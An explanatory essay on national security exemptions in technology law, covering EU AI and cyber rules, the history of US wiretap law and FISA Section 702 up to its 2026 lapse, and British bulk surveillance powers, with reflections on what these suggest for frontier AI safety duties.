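# National security exemptions in technology law and what they predict for AI rules

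## What a national security exemption is and how laws write one

A national security exemption is a provision that frees an activity, a body or a product from a law's duties on grounds of defence, intelligence or national security. Such exemptions are common in technology law. Chiara and Ajanovic, in *The Cyber Resilience Act as another brick in the (useless) wall* (2026), list EU examples in the General Data Protection Regulation, the ePrivacy Directive on confidential communications, the NIS2 Directive on network security, the AI Act, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for connected products. American and British statutes contain similar exemptions, some of them much older. The wording varies, and a few words can decide whether an agency is exempt from one paragraph of a law or all of it, and whether the company that supplies the agency is exempt too.

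### Why legislatures exempt security work

Much regulation requires companies to document what they do, report what goes wrong and let outsiders check. An intelligence agency that did the same would inform the people it watches, and governments have written that objection into treaties. Under Article 346 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two founding treaties, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security". The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) has a similar clause. Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish a test result but a weaker reason not to run the test, although this distinction is harder to maintain when the law requires an outside tester, because the test itself then reveals the system to an outsider.

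The second concern is speed. Duties to consult, assess and wait for approval take time that a military commander may not have, and rivals may not observe them. Most of the technology executives and former officials at a US Senate forum on AI and national security in late 2023 wanted agencies to adopt AI rapidly, according to two dissenting participants who wrote Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* sets out the defence case that civilian rules could narrow the range of tools companies offer, lead judges to apply civilian standards to military work, and add cost and risk while the United States competes with China. It argues that exemptions will not prevent these effects, because the same technology serves civilian and military markets, and that the defence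 community should join the civilian debate instead of relying on exemptions.

Constitutions also assign responsibility for defence to particular offices and institutions. *The paradox-ridden relationship between the constitution and security* points to provisions on war and peace, the armed forces and emergency powers. In the United States, the President commands the armed forces and Congress makes rules for them, so giving a civilian regulator the power to halt a military deployment would invite a constitutional dispute, which an exemption avoids. But this reason supports a narrower exemption than governments sometimes suggest, because a regulator without the power to command the army can still regulate its suppliers.

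The EU has a further reason, because it holds only the powers its members have given it. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union starts from that rule. Its second paragraph requires the Union to respect the essential functions of the state, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security, and then adds: "In particular, national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." That last sentence does not mention law and order, and the EU does legislate on policing. The EU's power to regulate an activity can therefore depend on whether it counts as national security or as ordinary crime-fighting.

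The phrase "sole responsibility" can also be read in two ways. It may mean only that the EU cannot run national security policy, or it may mean that nothing a state does for national security falls under EU law. The first reading fits better with the article's third paragraph, which requires member states to carry out their obligations under the EU treaties. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

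### The legal forms

The ePrivacy Directive, formally *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), contains two kinds of exemption. Article 1(3) is a scope exclusion, which puts a matter wholly outside the law, so none of the law's tests apply. The directive "shall not apply" to activities outside the scope of the old European Community treaty, "and in any case to activities concerning public security, defence, State security". Article 15(1) is a derogation, which keeps a matter inside the law but allows limits on rights and duties under certain conditions. A state may restrict the directive's privacy rights when the restriction is a "necessary, appropriate and proportionate measure within a democratic society" to safeguard national security, among other aims.

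Suppose a government orders phone companies to keep everyone's call records in case the security service needs them. Under the exclusion, a court asks only whether this is a State security activity, and if it is, the case ends. Under the derogation, the court asks whether the service needs everyone's records, and for how long. The directive's text does not make clear which clause applies. Article 15(1) mentions data retention, which suggests that its drafters expected at least some security measures to remain subject to the directive.

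International human rights treaties also differ in whether they exempt national security. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude it from its scope, as the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Council of Europe, which is behind that convention, nevertheless included a national security exception in its own AI treaty. European states that use the exception still have to answer for their AI systems under the older convention.

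British law lets a minister settle whether an exemption applies by signing a certificate. Under section 27 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a certificate that national security requires an exemption for certain personal data is "conclusive evidence of that fact". It can describe the data in general terms and can apply to the future. Only a Cabinet minister or one of two senior law officers may sign it. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate only if it finds, applying the principles of judicial review, that the minister lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it.

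Other clauses let the state judge its own need. Article 346 allows a member state to take "such measures as it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests connected with the arms trade. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade uses similar words (reproduced in a Cato Institute essay on trade and security). How much discretion "it considers" gives a state is disputed. In a submission quoted by the law firm Akin Gump, the US government told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible for review" by WTO tribunals.

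A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods in transit. Russia replied that the measures were necessary for its security and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The panel held, as the trade law centre tralac reports, that a state has discretion only in circumstances that an outsider can judge objectively. Measures under Article 346 must concern products on a list that dates from April 1958, which only a unanimous Council of member states can change, and they must not distort competition in goods without a specifically military purpose. The article's clause on withholding information has no such limits.

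Finally, a legislature or government can write a separate set of rules for security agencies, often secret or weaker than the general law. Part 4 of Britain's data protection statute does this for the intelligence services, and even it contains an exemption. *Certificate of the Secretary of State* (2024), published on the website of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, restates the statutory test, which exempts the services from listed provisions if exemption is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security".

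American policy on government AI took the same approach. The two critics at Just Security objected that President Biden's 2023 executive order and the draft policy under it largely left out the national security agencies. They would not have to obtain independent evaluations, test systems in real conditions, consult the people affected or offer them recourse. The critics wanted the same baseline rules for the whole government, with narrow, public adjustments where security strictly required them.

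The administration responded in October 2024 with a framework for national security AI. According to the Atlantic Council, the framework banned a short list of uses and required risk assessments before deployment for a longer list of "high-impact" ones. But a later president could revoke it because it rested on presidential authority, as did the civilian executive order, which President Trump revoked soon after taking office.

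### What decides how far an exemption reaches

A national security exemption can attach to a body, a purpose, a product or data. An exemption for a body, such as an intelligence service, covers everything the body does, including its staff records. The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, so whether it covers a piece of software can change with the software's use. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products that a manufacturer designs specifically to process classified information. This exemption stays with the product, so on Chiara and Ajanovic's reading, spyware that a firm can prove it developed exclusively for national security remains exempt even if a private company later deploys it. A section 27 certificate attaches to data.

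Without the word "exclusively", one military customer might be enough to exempt a general product from the law. The older ePrivacy exclusion has no such limit and covers any activity "concerning" State security. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission reads "exclusively" strictly, so a system used for both policing and intelligence stays under the Act. Chiara and Ajanovic (the latter works for the digital rights group EDRi) want the same reading for the Cyber Resilience Act because they regard its exemption clause as essentially the same as the AI Act's.

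The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act have similar national security exemptions, but they use the word "exclusively" differently. In the AI Act it qualifies how someone markets or uses a system, while in the Cyber Resilience Act it qualifies how someone developed or modified a product. If the police later borrowed a tool that its maker had built only for spies, the AI Act would then apply to it, but the Cyber Resilience Act might never apply.

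A strict reading of "exclusively" also works only if people can distinguish national security from related purposes, which Vogiatzoglou doubts. EU case law separates national security from public security by how serious and immediate a threat is, and a developer cannot know that when it puts a system on the market. Security services and police forces also increasingly work together, which makes the two purposes harder to separate within those institutions.

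The party that wants the exemption usually decides first whether it applies. British bodies may rely on the data protection exemption without a certificate, though a certificate saves them from having to prove that it applies. In its guidance for law enforcement, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, warns that "this is not a blanket exemption" and suggests that bodies ask whether compliance would raise a real possibility of harm to national security. A court or tribunal may review the body's decision later, but only if someone outside knows enough to complain. The ICO publishes a list of certificates but may withhold some or all of their text on security grounds.

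Whether an exemption covers private suppliers matters especially for AI, because security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry. British law lets suppliers share the exemption. The UK's privacy rules for electronic communications, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Regulation 28 National security*, do not oblige "a communications provider to do, or refrain from doing, anything" if national security requires an exemption. Certificates that ministers signed in summer 2024 for MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ also cover "processors and parties working with" the agencies, according to the ICO's *National security certificates*.

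This makes sense because an agency's secrecy achieves little if its contractor must disclose the same facts. While the 2018 statute was still a bill, the campaign group Privacy International objected that bodies with no law enforcement or intelligence role could rely on an "opaque and undemocratic" system of certificates. The objection is stronger where the law places its duties mainly on the supplier, since exempting the supplier may then leave nobody bound by them.

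### Frontier models and hollowing out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws define the category by the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act's nearest equivalent is the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which appears in an outline of the Act by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). Frontier safety duties are the legal duties on developers of such models to assess risks, publish a safety framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Some of them apply before the developer knows who all the users will be. A company may test one model and then sell it to both a hospital and an air force, and it is not obvious whether an exemption that depends on purpose would cover the test.

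Exemptions hollow out a duty when they leave it in law but remove it from the uses where the stakes are highest. A duty to report incidents would be hollow if it covered a customer service chatbot that gave wrong refunds but not a targeting system that picked the wrong building. The Cato Institute warns of the same problem in trade law, describing "a black hole in which the exceptions will become the rules". Reading the statute is not enough to tell whether this has happened, because agencies may rarely use a broad exemption and may interpret a narrow one broadly.

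We need the history of each law to learn how its drafters scoped the exemption, what widened it afterwards, who could challenge it, and which duties still bound the agency and its suppliers once the challenges had ended. An amendment, a secret interpretation or an unforeseen technology may have widened the exemption. In US federal courts, anyone who sues must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury, and that is hard when the programme is secret.

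## American wiretap law: from the 1968 carve-out to the lapse of Section 702

In 1968 Congress passed the first comprehensive federal statute on wiretapping. Police who wanted to listen to a call had to show a judge probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the tap would produce evidence of a serious crime. Under the statute's national security exemption, 18 U.S.C. 2511(3), nothing in it limited the President's constitutional power to take "such measures as he deems necessary" against foreign attack, or to obtain foreign intelligence essential to the country's security. A second sentence covered measures against the overthrow of the government and "any other clear and present danger" to its existence. The clause named no agency, set no procedure, and left open how much power the President had.

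### The Keith case

The Supreme Court took up that question in 1972, in a case that began with the bombing of a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Prosecutors charged three men with conspiracy and one of them with the bombing. When the defence asked about wiretaps, Attorney General John Mitchell acknowledged that he had approved warrantless taps to gather intelligence on domestic groups and that agents had overheard one defendant on them. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to disclose the recordings. The government challenged the order, and lawyers now call the case Keith.

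All eight justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion read section 2511(3) as leaving the President's powers unchanged, so the clause could not authorise a wiretap. The remaining question was whether the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, required a warrant. The government argued that judges lacked the expertise to assess security threats and that warrant applications would leak. Powell answered that judges regularly handle complex and sensitive matters, and that only the government appears when it applies for a warrant. He also thought security cases needed more protection than ordinary criminal cases, because "domestic security" is a vague idea and governments tend to suspect their strongest critics, so investigators should not decide on their own when to wiretap.

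The ruling covered only domestic threats. Powell expressly left open what the Constitution requires when the target is a foreign power or its agent, and suggested that Congress could write looser warrant rules for domestic security than for crime. Three federal appeals courts later recognised a "foreign intelligence exception" to the warrant requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). Those courts gave the government much the same freedom to surveil foreign targets that it had unsuccessfully claimed under the 1968 clause.

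### A secret court replaces the disclaimer

Public opinion shifted before the law changed. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that the executive branch had repeatedly spied on domestic groups without warrants because of their politics (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). The committee also reported that three telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of international telegrams for decades.

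Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. The act repealed section 2511(3) and made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. It also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where sitting federal judges would hear the government's applications in secret, without an opposing party. The government had to show probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent and was using the phone line or place to be monitored. It did not generally have to show that a crime had taken place.

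The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 replaced the 1968 clause, which had imposed no requirements, with a separate set of rules for foreign intelligence wiretaps. The agencies benefited too. Lower courts had supported warrantless foreign intelligence taps but the Supreme Court had not, and a court order removed the legal doubt for the officials who installed a tap and the company that helped them.

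FISA defined electronic surveillance in terms of 1970s technology, and this definition left foreigners outside the United States largely beyond the Act (House Intelligence Committee, 2023).

### What widened after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration bypassed the court because it considered FISA's procedures too burdensome. Intelligence agencies collected communications with one party abroad and one party they reasonably believed to be affiliated with a terrorist group. The administration relied on other legal theories, including the President's own constitutional powers, even though Congress had repealed the disclaimer about those powers 23 years earlier.

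The press exposed the programme in 2005, and the administration then asked the court to approve it. In January 2007 the court approved an order that let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link someone to al-Qaeda. In May the court insisted on making that decision itself for each target. The administration told Congress that individual orders consumed "considerable resources" and had created an "intelligence gap".

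This complaint had substance. By 2008 many foreign targets were using American internet providers, so two people abroad could gain the protection of an American court because their email passed through a server in California. Congress passed a temporary fix, the Protect America Act, in August 2007 and a lasting one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. The 2008 Act contained Section 702 and also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier warrantless programme.

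Section 702 replaced court orders for each target with yearly approval of a whole programme. Collection still works this way, although the section itself lapsed in June 2026:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign a certification, valid for up to a year, that names a category of intelligence such as terrorism or weapons proliferation. They attach procedures for choosing targets, limiting the use of Americans' information and searching the results. The court reviews the package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment.
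2. Analysts choose the targets. Each must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and likely to have foreign intelligence. The analysts enter "selectors", such as the target's email address, and the government directs the provider to hand over the communications. No judge makes a probable-cause finding about the target.
3. Agencies store what comes in and search it later. If a target in Dubai writes to a cousin in Detroit, the cousin's messages are in the store too. Officials call this incidental collection.

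The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. Under the parts of FISA that still require individual probable cause, there were 606 targets in 2025. Section 702 collection starts from selectors that analysts must individually justify, and ODNI therefore maintains that the law does not permit bulk collection. However, the collected data also includes messages from many people who are not suspected of anything.

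The court's review can have some effect. In February 2025 it refused to approve a new certification on drug trafficking because NSA and CIA procedures did not spell out the stricter test that FISA applies to information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

Full bulk collection came through a different law, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001), which let the FBI ask the court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that entire databases of call records were relevant, since analysts could not know in advance which calls would matter. This interpretation came from a secret court that had heard only the government, without any change by Congress to the word "relevant". Phone companies then supplied communications data on their customers' calls every day, most of which were between people with no connection to terrorism.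 The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders.

Congress most recently widened the law in April 2024, when the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act expanded the types of company that can receive Section 702 directives. Originally, the government could send them only to telecom carriers, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to communications. In 2022 and 2023 the surveillance court and its appeal court ruled that one company, a data centre according to the *New York Times*, fell outside that definition. The Act added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, but exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

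Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, told Congress that the change let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The list of exemptions tends to support this, since it includes restaurants, which would not need an exemption if the definition covered only data centres. The government had a real but narrow need, and Congress wrote a broad definition to meet it.

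### How often the FBI searched for Americans

Most of the argument over Section 702 concerns the third step. The FBI held data on only about 3 per cent of the targets in 2025, but it searches for Americans more often than the other agencies because it works mainly inside the United States. The figures below count distinct search terms, such as a name or phone number, linked to Americans. The first three come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022 and the rest from its 2026 edition.

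| Twelve months to November | FBI search terms linked to Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 peak is partly an artefact. About 1.9 million searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked up potential victims. The FBI's systems also counted a whole batch of search terms as American if one term in it concerned an American.

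The count fell by 96 per cent in 2022 because the FBI changed its search tools and internal rules, without any new statute. Until mid-2021, the tools included Section 702 data by default, so agents could search it without realising. The FBI then made agents opt in, and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 searches or more. It later issued new guidance and introduced compulsory training.

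The FBI was under pressure to do this. The surveillance court had demanded quarterly figures since November 2020, and in an April 2022 opinion it described the FBI's compliance problems as "persistent and widespread". Agents had run improper searches on protesters and on donors to a congressional campaign. Section 702 was also due to expire at the end of 2023, and the FBI needed votes in Congress to renew it. It is hard to tell from outside how much each pressure contributed.

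The 2024 Act then put several of the FBI's own rules into law and added others. An agent now needs a supervisor's or lawyer's approval and a written factual reason before searching for an American, except in emergencies. The Act bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, and the FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians or journalists. The number of searches for Americans fell by another 90 per cent. It rose 34 per cent in 2025, though ODNI describes the increase as slight.

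The Act also ordered an outside review, which the Justice Department's inspector general published as *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be engaged in "widespread noncompliant querying", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). The inspector general based this finding on the FBI's and the department's own oversight reports. Goitein objects that the FBI failed to track all of its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

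Some of the improvement also depends on FBI policy. The Act accepts a supervisor's approval, but the FBI decided to require a lawyer's, and compliance improved. The FBI later considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some searches. According to DOJ OIG, FBI leaders decided against this but kept the option open.

### Who could get into court

Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued over Section 702 on the day it became law. Their work involved confidential calls to people abroad whom the government was likely to target. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls, and the majority required an injury that was "certainly impending". Money they had spent to avoid surveillance, such as on flights to meet clients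 in person, did not count because they had chosen to spend it. The targets were secret, so hardly anyone could have met this test.

Four months later, the Snowden leak supplied the missing proof for a different programme. The leaked order named a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The court wrote that the government's reading of "relevant" was "unprecedented and unwarranted". By then the programme had run under court orders for nine years. Congress ended it weeks later and left the records with the phone companies, from which the NSA could request them by specific search term. The NSA abandoned that system in 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

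Plaintiffs who have standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, even if the case cannot continue without it. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men from southern California alleged that an FBI informant had spied on their mosques because of their religion. An appeals court held that FISA's procedure for a judge to examine surveillance material in private replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but left the lower courts to decide whether the privilege justified dismissing the claims.

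Criminal defendants can challenge the surveillance more easily, because the government must tell them when it uses evidence derived from Section 702. The Supreme Court relied on that duty in 2013 when it rejected the concern that nobody could ever challenge the law in court. But the government did not always comply. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, on the way to Pakistan in 2011, and Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. Prosecutors did not disclose that some of the evidence came from Section 702 until after the judge had imposed a 15-year prison sentence.

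The case has since produced the most important rulings on searches. A federal appeals court held that the government may collect an American's messages with a foreign target without a warrant, but that searching the collected messages for the American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must itself be reasonable. It compared the store of messages to a "dragnet" and pointed out that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look inside it. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court, which held in February 2025 that such searches presumptively require a warrant. The trial court found that the foreign intelligence exception did not excuse the lack of one, because the FBI had searched over many months and could not explain how a warrant would have hindered it.

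The court agreed with the defence that the search required a warrant, but it refused to suppress the evidence because the agents had followed approved procedures in good faith. The case was on its second appeal in March 2026. The surveillance court held in 2024 that no warrant is needed, so two federal courts disagree on this question.

Defenders of the programme have two main replies. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority. The phone example seems closer, because a taxpayer files the return with the government, while the cousin in Detroit was writing to someone else. The second, practical reply is stronger. Former FBI director Christopher Wray said that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation,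 before they could show probable cause, and a warrant rule would prevent many of them. Critics accept that consequence because they think an agent without probable cause should not read an American's messages.

### The lapse of 12 June 2026

Section 702 has always had a sunset clause, and Congress has made most of its changes to the section when renewing it. The 2024 Act set it to expire on 20 April 2026. Short extensions moved the date to 12 June, while a three-year renewal passed the House and stalled in the Senate. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House rejected another short extension on 11 June by 198 votes to 218. The section then expired for the first time since 2008.

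Nineteen Republicans voted against it, among them Thomas Massie, who wanted a warrant requirement for searches. Nearly all Democrats also voted no, including long-standing supporters of the programme, because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. According to a fact sheet from Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, 147 House Democrats backed the 2024 renewal. Only seven voted for the extension in June 2026. FBI searches for Americans had risen by about a third between 2024 and 2025 but remained far below the 2023 level, the last full count before the 2024 renewal. However, the rules on these searches depend largely on approvals inside the executive branch, and Democrats no longer trusted its leaders.

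Collection continued after the lapse because the 2008 Act's transition clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in force at expiry valid until its own end date, and the court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March. Himes warned that this arrangement was untested in court, and the committee's Republican chairman feared that providers would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) gives reasons to doubt both worries. The clause expressly preserves the liability protections, and in 2008 the surveillance court enforced a directive under similar wording after the Protect America Act had expired.

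The transition clause removed most of the pressure of the deadline. Before June, members of both parties had predicted disaster. By mid-July, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), Congress had moved on to other business, partly because collection continued. Trump had also refused to sign any renewal without an unrelated bill on voter identification. An agency that obtains its yearly certification shortly before a sunset date can keep collecting for most of another year, whether or not Congress renews the power. The sunset still shifted the burden to supporters, who now need a majority to restore the power, whereas critics would have needed one to repeal a permanent law.

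In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill before January, when a new Democratic majority that is more likely to demand reforms takes its seats. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also want to renew it before then, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to deciding the matter in a bill that Congress has to pass (Guariglia, 2026, *EFF to Congress*).

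According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and there was no news of a final text in early December. The article also notes that the proposed warrant would protect only Americans. European courts have taken up the position of foreigners separately.

The Brennan Center calculates that the current certification will expire on 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target whose messages it collects from American providers. In a letter of 6 June, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would rest on the President's own powers, which Congress said in 1968 it did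 not intend to limit but later tried, in 1978, to place under court supervision.

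## British ministerial powers: secret telecom directions and data protection certificates

Parliament had given British ministers a broad statutory power over the phone network, so they had little need to claim inherent ones. Section 94 of the *Telecommunications Act 1984* let a Secretary of State give phone companies any general directions that appeared "requisite or expedient in the interests of national security" or of foreign relations. A company had to obey "notwithstanding any other duty" under the Act, so the section also exempted it from any duty under the Act that conflicted with a direction. The minister was supposed to lay each direction before Parliament, but could withhold it if disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. The minister could also forbid the company to disclose it.

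Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 did not refer to surveillance, involve a judge or set a time limit. In 2003 Parliament replaced "requisite or expedient" with "necessary" and required the minister to believe that each direction was proportionate, but it kept the secrecy rules.

### How general directions became bulk collection

From 1998, Foreign Secretaries used section 94 directions to obtain communications data for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Home Secretary issued similar directions for MI5, the domestic security service. The history of the GCHQ directions became public in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018). The tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, partly in secret.

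GCHQ officials first discussed with a company what data it could supply. They then sent the Foreign Secretary a written case, and the Foreign Secretary usually signed a direction that covered all communications on the company's network and required the company to hand over data "if requested to do so by GCHQ". GCHQ chose the data, sometimes by letter and often by word of mouth, and some companies never saw the direction they were obeying. In one case GCHQ and a company had agreed on two limited sets of data, but the direction the Foreign Secretary signed in January 2010 covered everything on the network.

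Outside oversight came late. The judge who oversaw interception learned of the directions in 2004 and gave some advice, but did not review them. In a March 2015 report, the Interception of Communications Commissioner wrote that the Prime Minister had recently asked for oversight of section 94, on a non-statutory basis for the time being. The government publicly admitted the bulk collection on 4 November 2015, when it published a draft of the law that would replace section 94.

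Privacy International had already gone to the tribunal, in June 2015. In October 2016 the tribunal held that section 94 allowed ministers to order the supply of bulk data under domestic law, according to the New Law Journal's digest of the ruling (2016). But it also held that the collection had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, until the day of the admission, 4 November 2015. Article 8 requires surveillance to have a basis in law that people can find out about, and people could not tell from section 94 how ministers were using it. The tribunal criticised the long period of secrecy and weak oversight but accepted the regime from that date, which allowed the collection to continue. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to the directions too.

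The second stage of the case concerned who had actually made the decisions. A GCHQ witness stated in 2017 that officials had "a purely formal" role and that the categories of data "are and always have been decided by the Foreign Secretary". After the tribunal asked for more detail, the witness substantially corrected the statement, and under cross-examination admitted not having fully read the file. The government changed its position, arguing that a minister who had authorised the collection of everything had also authorised GCHQ to take any part of it.

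The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this in July 2018, because GCHQ had never told the Foreign Secretary that it needed everything and had given flexibility as its only reason for such wide directions. Where GCHQ wanted particular classes of data and the minister signed a direction covering all data, the minister had unlawfully delegated the power. The practice had improved before the public knew of it. From 2010 the Foreign Secretary had to approve any change in the data, and from 2014 received a review every six months. The tribunal also found that, where GCHQ's errors had also reached the commissioners, the commissioners had been overseeing the agency without an accurate picture of what it did.

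Privacy International got much further than the American plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, who lacked standing. The British tribunal often assumes that the agencies engage in an alleged practice and rules on whether it would be lawful, so a claimant can challenge a secret programme without proving that it exists. In this case, the tribunal also had its own lawyer to examine the secret evidence.

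### The Investigatory Powers Act and the double lock

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced section 94 with a warrant for the bulk acquisition of communications data, and set similar rules for bulk interception, which also captures content. The process has four stages.

1. The head of an intelligence agency applies to a Secretary of State and lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the data. The minister must consider the warrant necessary for national security and proportionate.
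2. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. This is the "double lock". If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide. A bulk warrant lasts six months, and renewal goes through both locks again.
3. The Commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies, examine their records and report every year. The Commissioner must tell a person about a serious error that harmed them if this is in the public interest.
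4. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the tribunal, which can quash warrants, order the destruction of data and award compensation. The Act added a right of appeal on points of law.

While the bill was before Parliament, critics objected that the second lock was weak because commissioners apply the principles of judicial review and do not decide the matter afresh. The Act partly met this objection by requiring commissioners to take enough care to fulfil the Act's general privacy duties. Commissioners also see only what the agency and the minister supply, which became a problem with MI5.

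The Act goes further than American law by requiring analysts to get a separate targeted warrant before they pick out the content of messages from someone known to be in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man, even though the agency already holds the messages. American critics of Section 702 want a similar rule, but with a court requiring probable cause. The British rule does not cover communications data.

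The government's case for bulk powers is that many investigations begin with a fragment, such as a phone number found on a suspect abroad. Analysts want to know whom that number contacted before anyone had a reason to watch it, and a warrant aimed at known suspects cannot recover records that nobody kept. David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined this argument in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). His security-cleared team studied about 60 cases and internal agency documents. The team found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets, which are files such as passport or travel records that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. It found a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk hacking. Other methods could sometimes produce the same result, but they were often slower, more dangerous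 or more intrusive.

This is good evidence that the powers are useful, because the reviewers could check the agencies' claims against the files. Such reviews do not always favour the agencies. In 2014, an American oversight board with similar access found that bulk phone records collected under Section 215 had made no concrete difference to any counter-terrorism investigation it examined. But the British government had not asked Anderson whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The tribunal also supported the agencies in 2017, when it said that a duty to notify people whose data was in a bulk database would be dangerous and impractical, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*.

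### Testing the new system

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the interception law that the 2016 Act had replaced. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion grows as analysts move from collecting messages to searching and reading them. The old British law failed in three respects. A minister authorised warrants without independent approval, applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and terms linked to an identifiable person needed no prior internal approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material, which the government addressed by amending the 2016 Act in 2023.

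Parliament had already addressed the first of these criticisms by adopting the double lock five years before the judgment. Losing the case therefore did not force the government to stop bulk interception, which campaigners had wanted the court to rule out altogether.

There was also a dispute over whether ordinary courts could review the tribunal's decisions. Under its founding statute, no court could question those decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". In 2016 the tribunal held that a single warrant could authorise the hacking of a whole class of computers, and Privacy International asked the High Court to review that reading of the law. The government argued that Parliament had created a specialist court able to handle secrets, and that review by the ordinary courts would defeat its purpose. In 2019 the Supreme Court held by four to three that the clause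 did not clearly enough exclude review for errors of law. This allowed the High Court to rule in 2021 that the tribunal had been wrong and that the older hacking law did not allow such general warrants.

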